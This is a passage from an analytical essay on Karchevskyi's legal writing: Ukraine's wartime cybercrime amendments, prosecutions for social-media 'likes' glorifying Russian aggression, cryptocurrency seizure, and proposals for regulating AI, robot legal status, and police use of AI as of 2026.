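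Vladyslava Batyrhareieva, director of the Stashis institute, reaches a more moderate conclusion in *Законодавчі новели щодо кримінально-правового захисту інформаційного простору* (2022), a conference paper on the wartime amendments. She finds it excessive to apply part 5 to players who steal each other's items in online games, because such thefts have almost nothing to do with the war. She has no such doubts about attacks on critical infrastructure that disrupt essential services or the country's defence. She also finds it odd that martial law aggravates this offence but not the other computer crimes.

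Parliament narrowed the law in one respect. A note to Article 361 defines "significant damage" by a sum of money, which used to apply only to material losses. Parliament removed the restriction to material losses, so an attack that seriously harms people without costing them much money may now fall outside the definition. Movchan thinks this leaves too little for part 4 to cover. Veselovska and colleagues make the same criticism in almost the same words, so the two are best treated as one argument.

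Most of these critics accept that the state had to respond to the attacks but object to how parliament drew the boundaries. Their examples show what the wording permits, not how often prosecutors use it that way. The figures in Karchevskyi's article end in 2023 and don't separate the parts of Article 361, so his prediction is still untested. Testing it would mean examining convictions under part 1, which requires no proof of further consequences. In *Cybercrime* (2026), Nataliia Puzyrna and Vladyslav Padalka still reported problems in how lawyers classify offences under Chapter XVI and called for better legislation.

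### Prosecuting "likes"

Karchevskyi found a clearer case of primitivization outside Chapter XVI. In March 2022 parliament added Article 436-2 to the Code, which makes it a crime to justify or deny Russia's armed aggression, recognise it as lawful, or glorify those taking part in it. He studied the article on a team led by Batyrhareieva at the Stashis institute. The project's aims included assessing whether the law is effective and how it fits with freedom of speech (project record, Yevteyeva, Babenko and colleagues, 2023, *Criminal law and criminological principles of counteracting the glorification*).

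Karchevskyi reports that the courts dealt overwhelmingly with the least dangerous forms of the offence, "likes" on social media. He doubts that such judgments achieve what parliament wanted. If the public comes to associate glorification with pensioners "liking" posts, he argues, people will take real glorification less seriously and Russia will find it easier to use. The argument is reasonable, but the article contains no evidence that public attitudes have changed in this way.

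One of these cases reached the Supreme Court. It concerned a 70-year-old pensioner who had "liked" a post about a Russian military pilot, as Halya Coynash (2024) reports in *‘Ukraine is not Russia’*, an article for the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. The court upheld a one-year prison sentence, and Judge Arkadii Bushchenko issued a dissenting opinion.

Prison was an unusual outcome. Oleksandr Perepelytsia, a legal scholar in Kharkiv, collected the official figures for 2022 to 2025 and sampled almost 500 court decisions for *Між необхідністю та надмірністю* (2026), an article on whether society needs this prohibition. He counted:

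- 4,542 recorded proceedings, of which 2,097 went to court;
- 1,209 people convicted;
- 179 people sentenced to actual imprisonment;
- 955 people released from punishment.

Perepelytsia emphasises that only 3.9% of proceedings ended in prison and treats this as a sign that the prohibition works badly. The share of convicted people is a better measure, and about 15% of them went to prison while 79% were released from punishment. Even so, a low prison rate may only mean that judges recognised minor acts as minor. It supports Karchevskyi's description of the cases better than it supports the claim that the article fails to deter anyone. The offenders' ages also fit his description, since about seven in ten were 50 or older.

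There was roughly one conviction for every four proceedings, a far higher rate than under Chapter XVI, probably because "likes" are easier to prove. A "like" is visible to anyone and attached to an account, often under the person's own name, so an investigator can document it in minutes. The organiser of a bot network hides his identity and may be in Russia. If the police are judged by the number of cases they complete, they have good reason to pursue "likes" instead.

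Karchevskyi wants investigators to concentrate on people who run pro-Russian social media channels or create and maintain bot networks. Investigators could do much of this without a new law. He also wants the state to tell the public more about successful police work and the dangers of glorifying Russia's armed aggression against Ukraine. The project team produced a leaflet for citizens, *Як розпізнати глорифікацію збройної агресії рф проти України та протистояти їй?*, on how to recognise and resist such glorification.

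Perepelytsia cites Karchevskyi's criticism with approval but would instead amend Article 436-2 to cover only public acts, because private remarks reach few people and are hard to prove. According to Perepelytsia, Mykhailo Rubashchenko goes further in *Непублічні виправдовування, визнання правомірною, заперечення агресії / окупації* (2022), arguing that punishing private remarks that contain neither incitement nor hate speech fails the European Court of Human Rights' test for limits on expression. Perepelytsia's amendment would protect someone who defends the invasion in a private conversation, but it might not help the pensioner, since a "like" under an open post is arguably public. Karchevskyi's change of priorities would help her more, but only for as long as the police followed it.

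In the 2024 article, Karchevskyi supports his earlier argument against new bans on harmful content by citing the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. His source is the 2023 monograph he co-edited with Borysov and Shepitko. The effect is a good reason for caution about suppressing a post that hardly anyone has seen, but a weaker one when a channel already has a large audience.

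### Seizing cryptocurrency

Karchevskyi worries that Ukraine has too few rules for virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. When he wrote in 2024, parliament had passed a law on virtual assets, but it could not take effect until parliament amended the Tax Code. Criminals were already using cryptocurrency, and the police had no settled procedure for seizing it, storing it or valuing it in Ukrainian currency.

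Confiscating a suspect's laptop isn't enough to secure cryptocurrency, because anyone with a copy of the private key can still move the money from another device. Karchevskyi therefore recommends that officers transfer the cryptocurrency to a wallet their agency controls. But no regulation explained how an agency should create such a wallet or document the process, which could give the defence grounds to question what the police took and whether they kept all of it. He agrees with the recommendations of a 2022 international conference on criminal finances and cryptocurrencies that countries need rules for the circulation of virtual assets more than they need new criminal offences.

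## Artificial intelligence: regulation instead of prohibition

Karchevskyi thinks the state can't stop artificial intelligence from spreading, so it should write rules for using it. He takes much the same view of cryptocurrency. In *Socialization of Artificial Intelligence and Transhumanism* (2023), published in the Baltic Journal of Economic Studies, Karchevskyi, Losych and Germanov ask whether the law should ban or regulate a technology, if it regulates, by what method, and how the state can ensure people follow the rules.

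Since 2012, Karchevskyi has used the phrase "socialization of artificial intelligence" for the technical, social and legal problems of bringing AI systems into society, from who answers for a robot's crimes to which jobs will be left for people. The article uses "robot" and "artificial intelligence" as synonyms to avoid a long argument over definitions. This is a weakness because the reasoning moves between armed drones, computer programs and imagined machines with rights, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

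### Would a ban work?

Karchevskyi and his co-authors argue that a ban on AI research can't work even in principle, and they cite the Ukrainian scholar V. I. Borysov for the view that people will invent and spread dangerous technologies whether or not anyone wants them. They reason that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, cost less to develop than nuclear weapons, and that progress in computing will reduce the cost further. Criminals and terrorists will therefore be able to get them despite a ban. The police and security services would obey the ban, so they would be far worse equipped than the people they are fighting.

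They were answering a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories also expected autonomous weapons to be cheap, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that once a major power mass-produced such weapons, the weapons would reach the black market, so governments should ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control before the arms race began. They did not object to AI research in general.

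Chemical and biological weapons are the best precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Both can be much cheaper than nuclear weapons, and treaties ban both. The bans have sometimes failed. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty, and a Japanese sect released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995. But police can respond to a nerve gas attack with masks, detectors and antidotes, without having nerve gas of their own, and the chemical weapons treaty allows research for protection. A ban on autonomous weapons could make a similar exception, but its limits would be harder to enforce because software that guides an interceptor towards a drone may differ little from software that guides a drone towards a person.

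Some uses of AI are cheap, but building the strongest models is expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the leading developers now spend billions of dollars a year on computing. They also need large data centres and specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A government that wanted to restrict this work would have only a few companies to watch, though it would need other governments to do the same.

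Using a model that someone else has built is cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In 2025 it reported spending about $294,000 more to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Anyone can download both models, a later ban can't recall the copies, and a user with modest skills can train away many of the safeguards. Karchevskyi's premise thus holds for systems already released and for small drones that run on ordinary electronics, but not for the most powerful models before their release, when a ban would have the best chance of working.

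The war in Ukraine gives Karchevskyi a stronger argument than the one about criminals. If Ukraine gave up autonomous weapons and Russia kept them, Ukrainian soldiers would suffer for it. That is a reason to refuse a one-sided ban and to demand inspections in any treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without adopting a binding treaty. This suggests that a ban is hard to agree on, but it doesn't show whether one would work.

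The article's conclusion is narrower than some of its argument. It rejects an "absolute prohibition" and says that the law should encourage socially useful applications and reduce misuse, which leaves room for bans on particular uses. It borrows an example of encouragement from the American legal scholar Ryan Calo. In the late 1980s the Columbus-America company claimed a sunken ship, the S.S. Central America, that it had reached only with a remotely operated device. The court accepted that the company could take possession in this way. Karchevskyi and colleagues say that explosive growth in underwater technology followed. They give no figures, and demand from the oil industry or the navy could have had the same effect, but the case shows how a court can remove a legal doubt without a new statute.

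### From owners' duties to robots' rights

On the second question, the article describes two approaches, to be used one after the other. For now, the law should assign rights and duties to developers, owners and users. If a surgical robot injures a patient, for example, a court can ask whether the manufacturer designed it badly, the hospital neglected it or the surgeon misused it. RoboLaw, a European research project, took this approach to self-driving vehicles, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots.

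Later, as the machines become more complex, the law would give robots rights and duties. To explain why this idea sounds absurd today, the article gives the example of a Roman patrician telling the Senate that slaves are people and deserve equal rights. His listeners would have thought him ignorant of how society works, and might have accused him of a crime against the state. The story is a fair warning against rejecting an idea because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to think that robots resemble slaves, who were people even when the law denied it.

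Karchevskyi and his co-authors answer the usual objection that a robot can't be a subject of law because it follows a program and so has no free will. They take from Calo the idea of emergence, which is that a system can have properties that none of its parts has. Someone who had never seen a bicycle would not guess from the saddle, chain and wheels that together they let a rider move faster. In the same way, each element of an AI system follows a program and has no will, but as the technology develops there may be grounds to say that the whole system has one.

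This reply answers only the crude objection that a whole lacks will because its parts do. The human brain is a counterexample to that objection, since no single nerve cell has a will. But emergence doesn't determine which new properties a system will have. A bicycle, for example, gains speed but not will. Showing that a particular complex system has a will, and not just that it may have one, would require a test for will, which the paper doesn't offer. The paper concedes that Calo's arguments are disputable and suited to a legal system built on precedent.

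Legal personhood may not depend on this argument. Companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although nobody credits them with free will. Legislators treat them as persons because it is useful. Criminal law is stricter, since under Article 18 of Ukraine's Criminal Code only a human being who is sane and old enough can commit an offence. Even so, since 2014 Ukrainian courts have been able to fine or liquidate a company over certain crimes that its officers commit.

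Oleksandr Radutnyi, a criminal lawyer in Kharkiv, seems to have had the company model in mind. In *Criminal liability of the artificial intelligence* (2017), he examined whether AI embodied in a robot could be an object or a subject of criminal-law relations. He wrote of "electronic entities" and of criminal measures against them, much like the Criminal Code's measures against legal entities, about which he had already published. He also drew on a 2016 conference paper by Karchevskyi about robotics and criminal law. Karchevskyi and colleagues report that by 2018 Radutnyi was proposing to treat AI as a subject of law. They count him as a supporter of the idea, along with T. G. Katkova, who wanted the Civil Code to cover liability in robotics. They differ from him mainly on timing, since they leave legal status to a later stage and think the developer-owner-user scheme is right for today's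 machines.

The comparison with companies also shows a weakness in both proposals. A company has assets that a court can use to compensate victims, and people who lose money when it is fined, but a robot would have neither unless the law gave it property or made someone insure it. If the robot alone were liable, its manufacturer would have less reason to make it safe. The 2023 article raises but does not answer the question of what punishment an AI should face for a crime, so it is hard to say what a robot's criminal liability would add to its owner's.

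### Courts run by robots

The article is most speculative on the third question, enforcement. It predicts that two new kinds of justice will emerge once robots have legal status. "Mixed justice" would settle disputes between robots and people, companies or society. "Artificial intelligence justice" would settle disputes between robots and act against robots that threatened social stability. Robots would run the second kind, apparently because human judges would lack the physical and mental capacity for it.

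For the robot courts, lawyers would turn the experience of human justice into precise algorithms rather than copy human courts, because robots have different bodies and needs. Karchevskyi and his co-authors illustrate the danger of copying with the risk-assessment programs that some courts use when deciding on detention or sentence. Such a program learns from past decisions. If judges used to imprison poor defendants more often, it will recommend prison for the next poor defendant. That decision becomes new data, and the next recommendation is harsher still. He and his co-authors would rather use AI and large datasets to widen the range of arguments a court considers.

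The article presents robot courts as a condition for keeping human control over society. But if people can't keep up with the cases, they can't easily check the judgments either, and control passes to whoever writes the algorithms. Human appeal judges could review a sample of decisions, or people could keep the power to switch the system off, but the article discusses neither option.

Avdeeva (2023), a researcher at the Stashis institute, where Karchevskyi also worked, is more cautious about the use of AI by today's courts and investigators. In *Проблеми використання систем штучного інтелекту у правозастосовній діяльності*, she holds that AI may only assist the officials who make procedural decisions. Her rule concerns proceedings between people, so it doesn't exclude a special court for robots, but it would exclude a robot judge from "mixed justice", where a human could lose the case.

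### If autonomous AI never arrives

Halfway through, the article questions its own premise, reporting growing scepticism about whether fully autonomous AI is possible. It cites the historian of technology David Mindell, who studied robots in use and described full autonomy as one of the myths about them. It also repeats an unconfirmed suspicion that the people who predict such AI tend to know little about the engineering. If those predictions are wrong, proposals for robots' rights and courts have nothing to apply to.

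Some of these doubts have held up better than others. AI agents now carry out long tasks in software and research with little supervision, so it would be wrong to dismiss autonomy as a layman's fantasy. Mindell's observation that working robots depend on the people around them still matters for liability, because those people are the ones a court can question. Even a machine that acts alone for days may not have anything a lawyer would call a will.

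The article considers an alternative, transhumanism, which holds that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Karchevskyi and his co-authors list many possible dangers. Employers might prefer workers with implants, or the authorities might bar people with implants from certain places for security reasons. Corporations might steer human evolution in their own interests. Malicious software might injure thousands of people at once through the devices in their bodies. Lawmakers would also have to decide how far to protect "morphological freedom", a person's right to alter their own body.

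Their answer comes from the design of nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft. Engineers equip both with several backup systems for the same task, built by different teams from different components. If one system fails or raises a false alarm, the others keep working. They want the law to require similar diversity in technology generally. With many kinds of implant in use, they say, an "epidemic" that disabled all of them would be impossible.

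"Impossible" is too strong. Different manufacturers often buy the same chips and use the same software libraries, so one flaw can affect many products. Separate teams also make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. The analogy also fails because all of a reactor's backups protect the same reactor, whereas a patient whose pacemaker fails gets no help from a neighbour's different model.

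Diversity would still limit how many people one attack could hurt, and it would make customers less dependent on a single corporation. It does much less against deliberate misuse of AI, because a criminal with fifty systems to choose from needs only one with weak safeguards. The article also doesn't specify who would have to comply. A regulator could refuse to license a tenth product built on the same component, or the state could pay for alternatives, and these are very different policies. Karchevskyi usually prefers non-criminal remedies, but here he and his co-authors expect criminal law to punish violations of the diversity requirement.

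### Laws that don't name the technology

Enforcement would also require constant monitoring of how people develop and use these technologies. The authors think the evidence will be too complex for the usual arrangement, in which a lawyer puts questions to a technical expert. They expect law and engineering to converge and new legal professions to appear.

They also conclude that laws should be technologically neutral, because any law that refers to a specific technology will very soon be outdated. Their example is Article 190 of the Criminal Code, which raised the maximum penalty for fraud from three years to eight if the offender used a computer. When the Code took effect in 2001, mainly large corporations used electronic payments, so the use of a computer was a reasonable sign of serious fraud. Once ordinary people shopped and banked online, a petty swindle could carry the same penalty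 as a large one.

They worry more about too much regulation of personal data than too little. Countries without access to new information technology fall further behind, and they think Ukrainian rules on personal data and state information resources partly block the technology's development. Their first recommendation is to liberalise and deregulate the processing of personal data as far as possible. They expect wider use to create a market for better protection. This is risky, because a company that loses its customers' data doesn't bear most of the harm, and in wartime a leaked address can put a soldier's family in danger.

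The article ends its analysis with what it calls the global problem, the legal regime for all the data humanity is accumulating. People today can't foresee what later generations will do with their data, just as the creatures that lived while coal was forming could not have foreseen metallurgy or power stations. Karchevskyi and his co-authors suggest borrowing from the rules on mining and archaeology, and deciding whether such data should belong to a people, to the whole planet or to anyone who wants them. The question has become practical sooner than the coal comparison suggests, because AI developers already train models on decades of accumulated text and images. Mining law is an imperfect guide because data, unlike coal, can be copied and reused by any number of people. A permit system for data would therefore have to protect privacy and share out the profits rather than ration a supply.

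### The programme for Ukraine

A year later Karchevskyi had moved from robots' rights to what the police may do with software. In his 2024 article on information security, Karchevskyi notes that the international debate has become more practical, and that governments now regulate AI both to reduce risks and to encourage economic change. He lists Ukraine's weak response to the criminal use of AI among the main problems in his field, together with its inadequate work on using new technology against crime. His programme has three steps:

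1. Parliament should define an AI system in law, to fix what the rules cover and give lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary.
2. It should sort AI systems into classes by risk, as the European Union does, and set requirements for developing and using each class in proportion to the danger.
3. It should add special rules for law-enforcement agencies on top of the general ones.

The reason for the third step comes from a 2023 paper he wrote with D. O. Kukovynets on the use of AI by police and courts, which compared foreign experience with the options for Ukrainian legislation. If the police use AI without a statute that clearly sets how far they may limit people's privacy, a court could find their work unlawful on formal grounds alone, because they did not act "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The European Court of Human Rights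 normally asks whether an intrusion had a proper basis in law before it asks whether the intrusion was necessary, so a useful and proportionate search could fail at the first step.

This argument is more convincing than any in the article on robots, because it relies on a test that courts already apply. Ukraine's police law allows officers to use cameras and databases, so a dispute would probably be about whether these general powers are clear enough to cover uses such as facial recognition. A new statute would remove that doubt, but it would not by itself make any particular use of AI necessary or fair.

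The programme is in tension with the 2023 article on two points. Karchevskyi and his co-authors had avoided defining AI and had predicted that laws naming a technology would not last long, but he now wanted a statutory definition of AI. Risk classes soften this conflict because they base most duties on a system's purpose, which changes more slowly than how it works. The second conflict concerns personal data. A state can't deregulate its processing as far as possible and also set clear limits on police use of it, unless the deregulation applies to companies and researchers and the limits apply to officials. Karchevskyi may well intend this division, but neither article states it.

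### Ukrainian law and practice in 2026

Ukrainian agencies are already using AI without waiting for a statute. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Ukraine*, as of June 2026 investigators use Clearview AI to identify people by comparing their faces with a large collection of images from social networks and other websites. Safe City is a nationwide AI-enhanced video surveillance network. When probation officers write pre-trial reports, they enter information about a person into a program called Cassandra, which estimates how likely that person is to reoffend. The 2023 article warned about bias in this type of tool, and a judge may see Cassandra's estimate before deciding on a sentence.

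Legal scholars have pointed to the gap for years. Striltsiv and Fedorenko (2022), in *Problems of legal regulation of the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, wrote that the National Police's use of AI had created several problems for the rule of law. Herasymenko, Artemov and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ukrainian Law Enforcement*, were still discussing regulatory challenges, this time in protecting critical infrastructure.

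Ukraine has made slow progress on the first two steps of Karchevskyi's programme. A 2020 government concept paper defines AI but is not a statute. In 2023 the Ministry of Digital Transformation published a plan to start with voluntary tools for companies and then introduce a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. *Legal principles of the use of artificial intelligence in Ukraine* (Perederii, 2025) links alignment with EU rules to making the economy more attractive to investors. The research service of Ukraine's parliament has studied how the country could adopt European rules on AI in the courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Proceedings* (Zabolotna, 2026) still treats the EU's risk classes as something Ukraine's administrative courts might adopt in future.

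Copying the European model would bring in some of the prohibitions that Karchevskyi is wary of. The AI Act forbids using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime. It classes other tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk and sets requirements for their data quality and human oversight. Cassandra would have to meet at least those requirements. The Act also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, which would put Ukraine's use of Clearview AI in doubt. The Act gives no guidance on autonomous weapons, Karchevskyi's main example of a technology that no law can stop, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.
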